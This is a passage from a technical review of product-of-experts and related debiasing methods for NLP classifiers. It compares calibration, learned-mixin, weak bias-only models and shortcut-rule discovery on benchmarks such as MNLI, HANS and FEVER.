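| HANS; word overlap | 61.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| HANS; BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 61.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
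| MNLI hard examples; hypothesis only | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Temperature scaling is the cleaner test because it changes only the confidence. It added 0.2 to 1.3 points, never more than the standard deviation of the uncalibrated product's scores. It helped on every test set, though, so a small real effect seems likely. Dirichlet calibration added up to 3.9 points, but it also raised the word-overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from making the bias-only model more accurate rather than better calibrated. On image classification, calibration helped inconsistently, possibly because people rarely disagree about whether a photo shows a bird or an elephant.

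Overconfidence can also reduce in-distribution accuracy. A second theorem states that, with two labels, the debiased model fails to predict the best in-distribution label exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the whole input justifies. The product's results fit this, as Dirichlet calibration raised accuracy on ordinary MNLI data from 82.8% to 84.1% with the overconfident word-overlap model and lowered it from 83.2% to 82.7% with the underconfident hypothesis-only model.

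### When the main model can tell that the cue is wrong

A bias-only model can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in ways that the main model can predict. To study this, Clark and colleagues ran a third MNLI experiment with artificial tokens, in addition to the two described earlier. In all three, the bias-only model received only the first token of the hypothesis.

- **Indicator:** the first token names the correct label 80% of the time.
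- **Excluder:** the first token names the correct label only 3% of the time.
- **Dependent:** a token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first token is reliable. In 80% of examples the last token is "0" and the first token names the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20% the last token is "1" and the first is random.

The main model was a recurrent network. The table gives its accuracy on test data with a random first token and on test data that follows the training pattern. The last column gives an upper bound, which is the accuracy of a model whose training data also had random first tokens.

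| Design | Test tokens | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin+H | Ordinary, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | random | 69.36 | 75.44 | 76.27 | 76.29 | 76.77 | 78.94 |
| Indicator | as in training | 86.49 | 82.74 | 81.32 | 81.35 | 77.65 | 78.94 |
| Excluder | random | 68.06 | 70.36 | 77.33 | 77.80 | 77.90 | 78.94 |
| Excluder | as in training | 83.56 | 83.29 | 80.41 | 78.86 | 78.57 | 78.94 |
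| Dependent | random | 63.23 | 69.81 | 71.85 | 75.75 | 75.79 | 78.86 |
| Dependent | as in training | 87.90 | 85.50 | 84.98 | 77.70 | 76.65 | 78.86 |

In the Indicator and Excluder designs, the first token depends only on the label, so the independence assumption holds, and the product comes within three points of the upper bound. Reweighting does much worse on Excluder because its weights are nearly uniform there. The few examples where the token matches the correct label get almost twice the usual weight, but this only raises their share of the total weight from 3% to about 5.5%, compared with 33% in balanced data.

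The product's weak result is on Dependent, seven points below the upper bound. Across the whole training set, the first token is right about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × ⅓), and the bias-only model learns this rate. But when the last token is "1", the first token is right only a third of the time. The main model's input includes the last token, so it can learn when the bias-only model is overconfident and subtract the expected error from its own output. With no other evidence, the optimum p(y | x) / b_y gives the label named by the first token a probability of only about 6% in these cases. Clark and colleagues measured an average of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. The measured effect is probably milder because the sentences themselves usually give strong evidence for one label.

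When the last token is "0", the bias-only model's 79% is instead too low, because the first token is right 90% of the time. With no other evidence, the optimal main model gives the label named by the first token a probability of about 55%. The main model should therefore keep some of the original bias in these cases, which would explain why its accuracy is still 13 points higher when the tokens follow the training pattern.

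Liu and colleagues' proof doesn't require independence, but it doesn't rule out this failure either. It assumes that examples with a given label and a given first token have the same distribution in training and testing. The Dependent data violates this assumption. In training, examples with a misleading first token mostly end in "1", but in testing they don't, because the first token is random regardless of the last token.

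Something similar could happen with natural biases. In about half of the MNLI examples that McCoy and colleagues counted as contradicting the word-overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A bias-only model that measures only overlap would still predict entailment for these pairs. The main model has access to the negation, so it could learn to assign too little probability to entailment whenever that pattern appears.

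One response is to push the two models towards independence during training. Clark and colleagues (2020) fit a small classifier on top of each model so that each predicts the label as well as it can by itself, then combine the predictions by the formula from the derivation. If both models contain the same information, the ensemble uses it twice and its predictions get worse, so training tends to remove the information from one of them. On NLI, the gain was only 0.2 points on HANS and 0.3 on hard MNLI examples, but it was about five points on one set of digit images with coloured patches.

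### Learned-mixin

The other response is to let the main model turn the bias-only model up or down. Clark and colleagues call this method learned-mixin, and compute the ensemble as

softmax(log p + g(x) · log b).

Here g(x) is a learned weight, unrelated to the g(x) in the earlier definition of dataset bias. It equals softplus(w · h), where h is the main model's last hidden layer, w is a vector trained with the rest of the model, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). Softplus is always positive, so the weight can't reverse the bias-only model's ranking of the classes. Multiplying log b by g(x) raises each probability b_k to the power g(x) before rescaling. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary product, a weight near 0 nearly removes the bias-only model's influence, and a weight above 1 makes that model's predictions more confident.

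This worked well on Dependent. The average weight was 0.00 when the first token was unreliable and 1.91 otherwise. In the unreliable cases, the main model gave the named label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%, and overall accuracy rose to 75.75%. A weight of 1.91 is probably a little too high, because it raises a bias-only probability of 79% to about 96%, while the token is right 90% of the time.

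The weight also followed the cue's reliability on a natural dataset of questions about photos, where the bias-only model received only the question type. For questions beginning "Is this a", that model's most probable answer was "no". The weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" is not a sensible answer. Across the test set, the rank correlation between the weight and the bias-only model's expected accuracy was 0.77.

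### Collapse and the entropy penalty

Raising b to the power g(x) is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example, so learned-mixin could in principle correct a badly calibrated bias-only model. But minimizing the training loss doesn't require this correction. With the ordinary product, b is fixed and there is one best main model. With a learned weight, the main model's target is p(y | x) divided by b_y to the power g(x), and any value of g(x) can give the same ensemble. If g(x) is 0, the target is p(y | x) itself, with all its bias, and the loss is as low as for a debiased solution.

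Training did sometimes end with a low weight. On a question-answering test whose passages contain misleading extra sentences, the average weight fell to 0.13, and learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training. On another test, whose questions ask about places missing from the training questions, the average weight was 0.25. Because learned-mixin has no single optimum, the theory behind MoCaD doesn't cover it. Calibrating the word-overlap model first lowered learned-mixin's accuracy on HANS, from 65.5% to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration, though the scores varied by about three points between runs.

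To prevent the collapse, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the loss, a variant they call learned-mixin+H. The penalty is a constant times the entropy of the weighted bias-only prediction, softmax(g(x) · log b). Entropy, H(z) = −Σ_k z_k log z_k, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), it is 1.10 when g(x) is 0, 0.64 when g(x) is 1 and 0.16 when g(x) is 2. The penalty is therefore largest when g(x) is 0 and the ensemble ignores the bias-only model. With the penalty, the average weights in the two question-answering experiments rose from 0.13 to 5.16 and from 0.25 to 5.01. Clark and colleagues attribute the high values in the first experiment to a very weak bias-only model, which gives every word in a sentence the same score and so leaves room to scale up its predictions.

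However, entropy keeps falling as the penalty's weight grows, so a strong penalty can make the bias-only prediction overconfident, and the main model then learns to predict against the cue. This raises scores on some test sets. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, the dataset of questions about photos, where the common answers to each type of question in training are roughly the rare ones in testing. A model can therefore score well by inverting what it learned. Even a method that answers at random beat the best published results on some types of question. The paper includes learned-mixin among the methods whose results this problem affects.

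The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Clark and colleagues had no separate validation data with the right kind of shift, so they chose it using the test sets. Their values range from 0.005 on the synthetic data to 2.0 on the question-answering test with misleading sentences, so a value that works for one bias is a poor guide to the value needed for another. Anyone without labelled examples of the shifted data would have to guess.

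## Where does the bias-only model come from when nobody has named the bias?

Most of the bias-only models described so far use a cue that someone had already found. Their input is only part of the example, such as the hypothesis, or a few features, such as word overlap. For instance, question-answering models tend to pick answers from sentences that resemble the question, so Clark and colleagues (2019) scored each sentence of a passage by its word overlap with the question, using TF-IDF to give rare words more weight.

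A bias-only model built around a chosen cue may correct only for that cue, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found. When Clark and colleagues trained BERT with a hypothesis-only model in 2020, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 79.8% on hard MNLI examples but only from 61.0% to 62.2% on HANS. Finding the cues also takes time. The studies that documented SNLI's hypothesis cues appeared in 2018, three years after the dataset was released.

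Several methods learn the cue during training instead. They weaken the bias-only model, on the premise that spurious cues are simpler than the task, so a weakened model will learn the cues and little else.

### A small model

Sanh and colleagues limit the number of parameters in the bias-only model. They use TinyBERT, a two-layer version of BERT with 4 million parameters, while the main model is a BERT with 110 million. They train TinyBERT on all of MNLI and freeze it before training the main model. TinyBERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data is 67%, compared with 84% for BERT. On HANS, it is right 99.8% of the time when the overlap rule gives the right answer and 0.4% of the time when the rule gives the wrong one.

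To see what TinyBERT had learned, they sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words. So TinyBERT had picked up the two best-known MNLI biases, although nobody had specified them. It also seemed to associate words such as "dull" and "boring" with contradiction. However, a sample of confident errors can't show how TinyBERT arrives at its correct answers, and the product also discourages the main model from learning whatever produces those correct answers.

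Training with the product raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, and lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs where overlap helps. Accuracy on the hard MNLI examples did not improve (76.5%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary training), which is odd given how clearly TinyBERT had learned the negation cue. Adding back some of the ordinary loss raised it to 77.6%.

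On FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a larger gain with a claim-only model, from 56.5% to 66.3%, but the calibration experiments described earlier reached only 62.0% with one. Knowing the bias may help here, but the two claim-only results differ by about four points.

### A large model with little data

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) keep the full-size network and restrict its training data instead. They first planted a cue in MNLI by adding a number to 30% of the hypotheses. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those cases, depending on the experiment. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test examples with a matching number and wrong on nearly all with a mismatched one, which showed that it learned the cue well before the task.

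An early checkpoint of BERT might therefore serve as the bias-only model, but its predictions are not confident enough. After one pass through 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its predicted labels a probability of only about 40%. With b = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and an untrained main model, the push on the favoured label when it is correct is 0.60, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, so using the product would change training very little. Three passes through 2,000 examples made the predictions much more confident, and Utama and colleagues use this version for MNLI.

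They chose the sample size and number of passes from the training data alone. The bias-only model had to be right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not trained on, and more than 90% of its predictions had to have a confidence above 0.9. These requirements deliberately make it overconfident, which can teach the main model to predict against the cue (see the last section). But the bias-only model scores examples it never trained on, so its confidence can't come from having memorised their labels. TinyBERT trains on the same examples it scores, so its confidence can come from memorisation.

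With this bias-only model, the product raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.9% for a model built on overlap features. On FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.3%, compared with 66.2% for a claim-only model. Utama and colleagues took the figures for known biases from earlier papers, so differences of about a point mean little.

They also trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates, and tested on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.4, compared with 61.2 for overlap features. On duplicates it fell from 48.7 to 44.1, while overlap features raised it slightly. A debiased model that answers "duplicate" less often would produce this pattern, so the large gain overstates the improvement.

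Debiasing without targeting a particular cue could make the main model more robust in general. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four other NLI datasets. Compared with ordinary training, debiasing against overlap alone lost about half a point on two of the datasets, while using a bias-only model trained on a subset of the data gained 0.4 to 3.0 points on all four. They debiased these models with confidence regularisation, which trains the main model to imitate a second model's predictions, softened on biased examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about product-of-experts ensembles.

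A random sample of 2,000 examples might miss the cue. Utama and colleagues trained ten bias-only models with different samples and starting weights, and most behaved alike, with 61% to 65% accuracy on ordinary MNLI data. They also report one that did no better than guessing. This failure is easy to notice, and they suggest drawing another sample when it happens. Mendelson and Belinkov note a failure later in the procedure, where some of their runs with the product and with debiased focal loss did not converge when the bias-only model was trained on a subset of the data.

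### Two models trained together

The mixed capacity ensembles that Clark and colleagues introduced in 2020 train a low-capacity and a high-capacity model at the same time. The low-capacity model has at most half as many parameters, and the total loss is

loss of the ensemble + 0.2 × loss of the low-capacity model alone.

Both models could learn a simple cue, but the extra term makes the loss lower when the low-capacity model learns it. The high-capacity model learns more complex patterns because it represents them better. The method also pushes the two models to be independent, as described earlier.

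For MNLI, the low-capacity model is a neural bag-of-words model and the high-capacity model is BERT. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on hard examples and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS. Each gain is about half of what a bias-only model built for that bias achieved, but a single run produced both gains without anyone naming either bias. The weight of 0.2 depended on knowledge of the test biases, however, because Clark and colleagues chose it using examples from the shifted data. They used the same value for every dataset, which makes it less likely that the choice suits only these tests.

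Joint training matters in Clark and colleagues' method. When they trained the low-capacity models first and froze them, the results were always poor and sometimes close to random guessing. Sanh and colleagues, however, froze TinyBERT successfully. The results probably differ because Clark and colleagues deliberately picked low-capacity models that perform well alone, so these models had already learned a good part of the task and the product discouraged the main model from learning that part.

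The difference in capacity between the two models also matters. When both were copies of the same model, the results were often worse than with no debiasing. The copy meant to learn the cues often did at least as well on ordinary data as the other copy, so it had probably learned complex patterns too. Using early layers of BERT as the low-capacity model also failed on MNLI, possibly because even these layers can represent a lot.

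### One expert per label

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* keeps the small model but changes its training. In experiments on MNLI and FEVER, a model that chose among all the labels learned biased examples more slowly than models that each decided about one label. It also became confident sooner on bias-conflicting examples, which suggests that it had started to learn the real task, as a bias-only model should not.

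The method therefore trains one TinyBERT, called a bias expert, for each label, to separate that label (contradiction, entailment or neutral) from the other two. An ordinary TinyBERT first supplies a confidence q for each example. Training for the contradiction expert weights each contradiction by q^α, which favours easy ones, and every other example by (1 − q)^α, which favours difficult ones. A neutral pair with a negation is difficult for the first TinyBERT, so it gets more weight than an easy entailment pair with high word overlap. This makes overlap, a cue for entailment, less useful to the contradiction expert. The experts' combined output then serves as b.

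The table shows each method's accuracy on HANS next to its own baseline, because the baselines differ. Of the bias-only models here, only the one that uses overlap features targets a known bias. Its baseline comes from Utama and colleagues.

| Bias-only model | Ordinary training | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | 61.5 | 67.9 |
| TinyBERT | 62.4 | 68.8 |
| TinyBERT, with some ordinary loss | 62.4 | 67.9 |
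| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| Low-capacity model, joint training | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Bias experts, with some ordinary loss | 62.4 | 72.6 |

Bias experts have the best score, but they are right on only 51.8% of the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label, about the same as guessing between the two labels. They also beat the TinyBERT method on FEVER-Symmetric (68.1% versus 65.7%) and PAWS (58.1% versus 46.4%).

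Competition between labels can't explain all of this. The Quora task has only two labels, so "duplicate or not" and "non-duplicate or not" are the same question, and the gain on PAWS probably comes from the weights. The separate experts are the more likely cause on FEVER, where α is 0.01, so even an example with a q of 1% keeps about 95% of its weight.

### Is whatever is easy to learn spurious?

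The planted numbers show that BERT learns a blatant spurious cue early. These methods also need the cues learned early to be spurious, because the product removes useful cues along with spurious ones.

Handicapped models seem to learn some of the task. TinyBERT gets 46.7% of the hard MNLI examples right, compared with about 33% for guessing. The BERT models trained on 2,000 examples score 48% to 50% on examples where hypothesis cues fail and 56% to 59% on those where overlap fails. Other cues may explain some of these correct answers, since one cue can work where another fails, but they seem unlikely to explain all of them.

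The problem is clearer in other tasks. In questions about photos, "How many" reliably signals that the answer is a number, a pattern that is very easy to learn but also correct. Clark and colleagues therefore still use the low-capacity model at test time, but only to rule out answers it considers very improbable. The high-capacity model chooses among the rest. This raised accuracy on the shifted test set from 66.1% to 68.4%. Sanh and colleagues found something similar on question answering. With misleading sentences added to the passages, training with the product alone scored 54.9 F1, barely above the 54.0 from ordinary training, while adding some of the ordinary loss gave 56.8. They suspect that the product removed useful information the weak model had learned.

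Spurious cues can also be too complex for a weak model to learn. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that biases aren't guaranteed to be simple, but expect complex ones to do less harm because models are less prone to learn them. This is reasonable if the main model isn't much more capable than the bias-only model. As the gap between them grows, more cues may be learnable only by the main model, and the product doesn't protect against those.

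Their test on photos of animals shows that the premise can be far from true. The spurious cue was the background, such as water behind a fish. On the test images with the most misleading backgrounds, mixed capacity training raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.0%, while a bias-only model built to use small image patches raised it to 87.7%. The low-capacity model classified about 81% of ordinary images correctly by itself, so it had presumably learned a good deal about animals as well as backgrounds.

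### Too weak or too strong

A bias-only model that is too weak, such as the low-confidence BERT checkpoint or the run that never did better than chance, barely changes the main model's training, so it wastes effort but does little harm.

A bias-only model that is too strong does more damage. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with larger BERT models of up to 41 million parameters. As the bias-only model grew, the main model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell slightly at first and then sharply, to 28% with the largest version, which is worse than random guessing.

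If b equals the best prediction from the whole input, the optimum from the last section, p(y | x) / b_y, is the same for every label. That alone would reduce accuracy to about 33%. If accuracy is lower still, the main model must be choosing wrong labels more often than chance, as expected if the bias-only model is overconfident about examples it trained on.

The same main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads, but only 3% on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer. It predicted "non-entailment" almost every time, and its overall accuracy on HANS was 50%. Sanh and colleagues describe the 97% as higher out-of-distribution performance, but a model can score high on bias-conflicting examples by always rejecting the cue's answer. A high score on those examples is therefore not enough to choose the size of a bias-only model.

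### Making the bias stronger

Another response is to amplify dataset biases rather than remove them. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that filtering biased examples out of training data hides whether a model can overcome biases, since some subtle ones will probably remain. They propose automatically selecting, from existing datasets, a training set with amplified biases and a test set of examples that go against them. Across three definitions of bias, four datasets and two models, these splits were harder than both the original splits and hand-made challenge sets.

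This is a way of testing robustness, so it doesn't supply a bias-only model. Amplification could still make one easier to train, since a weak model finds a stronger cue more easily. But it can help only up to a point, because the main model needs counterexamples. Sanh and colleagues put a label in front of each hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI examples and varied how often it was correct. When it was correct at least 60% of the time, the product was more robust than ordinary training. As the rate approached 100%, the product's accuracy fell too, because few examples remained on which the cue was wrong.

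### Shortcuts as readable rules

All of these weak models represent the bias only implicitly, in a network's probabilities, so a researcher can't easily check whether it is spurious. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, instead describes each suspected shortcut as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. One rule returns true when the premise and hypothesis share more than half of the words in the shorter sentence, and another when the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations.

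The procedure has three steps before any debiasing:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 MNLI pairs, with the labels hidden, and proposes surface patterns along with code to detect them. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates.
2. A statistical test checks whether each rule is associated with a label, and repeats the check on held-out examples. The ten best rules go on to the next step.
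3. GPT-4o edits examples so that a rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than three points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the classifier counts as using the shortcut.

The last step matters because a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Of the ten MNLI rules, nine passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The verified rules include the familiar ones about word overlap and negation. Removing high word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negations lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

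The measured drop may overstate the effect of any single rule, because when several rules apply to an example, the edit removes them together. A human reviewer also judged that 5 of 50 edited NLI pairs no longer had the right label. Failing the test isn't good evidence that a model ignores a shortcut, either. The one rule that failed for both models matches pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Its average drop was 7.4 points, as large as for some verified rules, but only 27 edited pairs were available, too few for a reliable test.

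*UNMASK* also gives evidence that easy cues aren't always spurious. On two sets of film reviews, it found words such as "excellent" and "terrible" that strongly predict the label. None of the 13 rules tested there passed the last step, because edits that preserved the overall sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. A method that treats every strong, simple correlation as a bias would have flagged these words, even though a sentiment classifier should use them.

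*UNMASK* gives the verified rules to a simple bias-only model and trains the main model in a product of experts with it. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.0%. To test whether the elaborate search helped, *UNMASK* also trained BERT the same way with features from simpler methods. Ten single words associated with particular labels gave 60.5%, as did rules from a language model without the statistical checks. The advantage of about three points is uncertain, because each simpler method was run only once and the scores with the *UNMASK* rules had a standard deviation of about four points.

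On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the product did better with simpler features, ten single words, than with the *UNMASK* rules. Scores are the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and mentioned identity group, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. Ordinary training scored 59.0%, the product with the *UNMASK* rules 66.0%, and the product with ten single words 69.3%. With a different method, which retrains only BERT's last layer on balanced groups, the *UNMASK* rules scored 71.8% and the alternatives at most 68.2%. Leaving out the one rule that had failed a stricter version of the verification test changed the product's score by less than half a point.

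A bias-only model built from a list of single words raised accuracy on HANS by eight points, which is surprising because HANS tests for word overlap, and no list of single words can describe overlap. Part of the gain may therefore come from something other than modelling overlap, perhaps from a general tendency to predict entailment less often.

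## How much robustness do these ensembles buy?

In the experiments that introduced these methods, the product of experts raised scores on challenge sets by less than one point to almost ten points. Later work suggests that some of these gains were overestimates, and that correcting for one bias rarely makes a model more robust in general.

### The first results

The table combines the main results from Clark and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Each cell gives the challenge-set score, with the score on ordinary test data in brackets. "Weighted loss" means reweighting in Clark's rows and debiased focal loss with γ = 2 in Karimi Mahabadi's. Adversarial SQuAD is the question-answering test whose passages contain misleading extra sentences. Its scores are F1, and the others are accuracies. The NLI and FEVER models are BERT.

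| Training data and challenge set | Source | Ordinary training | Weighted loss | Product | Learned-mixin+H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | Clark and colleagues | 62.40 (84.24) | 69.19 (83.54) | 67.92 (82.97) | 66.15 (83.97) |
| SQuAD, Adversarial SQuAD | Clark and colleagues | 42.54 (80.61) | 41.55 (80.59) | 47.17 (78.63) | 51.84 (75.94) |
| VQA-CP | Clark and colleagues | 39.18 | 40.06 | 39.93 | 52.05 |
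| MNLI, HANS | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 61.88 (84.51) | 69.26 (83.95) | 66.31 (84.19) | – |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.49 (85.99) | 64.02 (83.07) | 66.25 (86.46) | – |
| SNLI, hard examples | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 80.53 (90.53) | 83.01 (89.57) | 82.15 (90.11) | – |
| MNLI, hard examples (mismatched) | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 77.55 (84.53) | 78.92 (84.85) | 79.23 (84.85) | – |

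The product beat ordinary training in every row, but it didn't consistently beat the simpler weighted losses. On HANS, both groups got better results with reweighting. On Adversarial SQuAD, reweighting lowered the score by a point, while the product raised it by 4.6 points.

On VQA-CP, the plain product gained less than one point and learned-mixin+H gained almost 13. Learned-mixin without the entropy penalty scored 48.69, so most of the gain came from letting the weight vary between questions. But VQA-CP rewards models that predict against the cue, so the 13 points overstate how much better the model understands photos. On Adversarial SQuAD, the penalty was essential. Without it, learned-mixin scored 42.25, slightly below ordinary training.

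The Adversarial SQuAD gains also depended on knowing how the test was made. Its misleading sentences never repeat numbers or pronouns from the question, so Clark and colleagues ignored those words when they measured overlap for the bias-only model. When they counted all words, the product gained 1.9 points instead of 4.6, and learned-mixin+H gained 5.8 instead of 9.3. The smaller gains better indicate what the methods offer someone who knows the bias but hasn't studied the test.

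### What a higher HANS score consists of

The overall HANS score hides large changes both on pairs where the word-overlap rules are right and on pairs where they are wrong. The figures below are the published scores averaged over the three rules.

| Model and training | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary (Clark and colleagues) | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 |
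| BERT, reweighting (Clark and colleagues) | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT, product (Clark and colleagues) | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| BERT, ordinary (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 98.4 | 25.4 | 61.9 |
| BERT, product (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 96.0 | 36.6 | 66.3 |
| Recurrent network, ordinary (Clark and colleagues) | 98.3 | 2.9 | 50.6 |
| Recurrent network, product (Clark and colleagues) | 75.2 | 32.2 | 53.7 |

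The two BERT models trained with the product have similar overall scores but very different gains and losses. The one from Clark and colleagues gained 45 points where the rules fail and lost 34 where they work. On pairs that test the simplest rule, that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, the losses were larger than the gains, so accuracy fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. The model from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained only 11 points where the rules fail but lost two where they work.

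Part of the difference may come from how Clark and colleagues weighted the training data for their bias-only model. Entailment counted as much as the other two labels together, although only about a third of MNLI pairs are entailments. A bias-only model trained this way overestimates the probability of entailment, and the main model then learns to underestimate it. That would raise the score on the pairs where the rules fail, even if the main model had learned nothing new about grammar.

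The method's limits are clearer with the recurrent network. After training with the product, it still predicted entailment for 75% of the pairs where that was correct and for 68% of the pairs where it wasn't. It relied less on overlap but had little other information to use. BERT probably benefits more because it can use grammatical information from its pre-training.

### Correcting one bias at a time

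Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested how specific the gains are by debiasing BERT against hypothesis cues, against word overlap, and against both.

| Bias-only model in the product | Hard MNLI examples | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Hypothesis only | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Overlap features | 77.90 | 66.31 |
| Both | 78.61 | 68.04 |

Debiasing against hypothesis cues didn't help on HANS. The score fell by 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the ordinary model's scores (1.9), so it may not be a real decline. Using both bias-only models kept most of the gain on the hard examples and did slightly better on HANS than using the overlap features alone.

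There is reason to expect that removing one bias will sometimes make another worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear model in which the genuine evidence and each shortcut add to the correct label's score when they point to it and subtract from it when they don't. In an invented example, the genuine evidence has a weight of 2, word overlap 3 and negation 2. For a contradiction with high overlap and a "not" in the hypothesis, the correct label's score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the model is right. If training removes the negation cue, the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the model is wrong, because the negation cue had been offsetting the overlap cue.

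Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls as training removes more shortcuts, although accuracy on other combinations can. Alavi studies training on edited examples, with experiments mostly on images. But an ideal product of experts also removes a cue's contribution to the score, so the same arithmetic should apply.

A broader comparison, *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied the product of experts to three biases in MNLI: overlap, hypothesis cues and sentence length. It tested each model on many datasets. The table gives scores for BERT. "Three models combined" is an ensemble of models that were each trained with reweighting against a different bias and are all run at test time.

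| Test | Ordinary | Product, overlap | Product, hypothesis only | Product, length | Product, all three | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI examples | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| MNLI examples with misleading hypothesis cues | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Pairs with misleading words in both sentences | 65.4 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
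| Synonyms and antonyms | 85.6 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Mismatched sentence lengths | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Average of four general NLI datasets | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary MNLI data | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

The overlap model gained 7.2 points on HANS but lost 3.8 on the MNLI examples with misleading hypothesis cues. The hypothesis-only model didn't improve on either test of hypothesis cues. Its bias-only model, a RoBERTa that scored 60.4% from the hypothesis alone, was stronger than most, so it may have captured useful information as well as spurious cues, and the product would have removed both.

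Including all three bias-only models in the product lowered the HANS score to 61.5%, which seems to contradict the good result Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got with two models. Correcting for sentence length is the most likely cause. That correction alone lowered the score by 4.3 points, so adding another bias-only model by default is risky.

The three models combined were at least as good as ordinary BERT on every test but one. However, combining models tends to help even without debiasing, so a fair comparison would be with three ordinary BERT models combined.

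### Transfer to other datasets

Challenge sets target particular failures, so another way to measure robustness is to test a model on datasets that other people built for other purposes. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve such sets. The product of experts improved accuracy on ten of them. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on matched MNLI and 0.5 points on mismatched MNLI. The researchers had expected no improvement on these two sets, because MNLI's biases resemble SNLI's.

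Most of the gains were small. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on SciTail and 2.6 on a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, but by less than one point on each of the other eight. An older recurrent network gained accuracy on nine of the twelve.

These gains also required labelled examples from each target dataset. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried seven strengths for the bias-only model and kept the one that did best on the target's development set. They argue that this is necessary because the datasets share SNLI's biases to different degrees. But they did not select the ordinary model from several versions in this way, and picking the best of several models helps even when none of them is debiased.

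*An Empirical Study* found that an ordinary BERT model was more accurate on a target dataset when it was selected using that dataset's own development set instead of MNLI's. The gain was 1.0 point on SICK (a dataset of short descriptive sentences), 1.2 on SciTail and 2.5 on a collection of converted datasets, but only 0.1 on RTE, an older NLI test. Most of the gains from the product are similar in size. When the same study used the product without adjusting its strength to the target, the average over four general datasets fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points with a single bias-only model and by 2.1 points with all three. Three of those four datasets were also among the twelve that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used. The two studies used different training data, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the evidence that the product improves transfer without target data is weak.

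### Differences between runs

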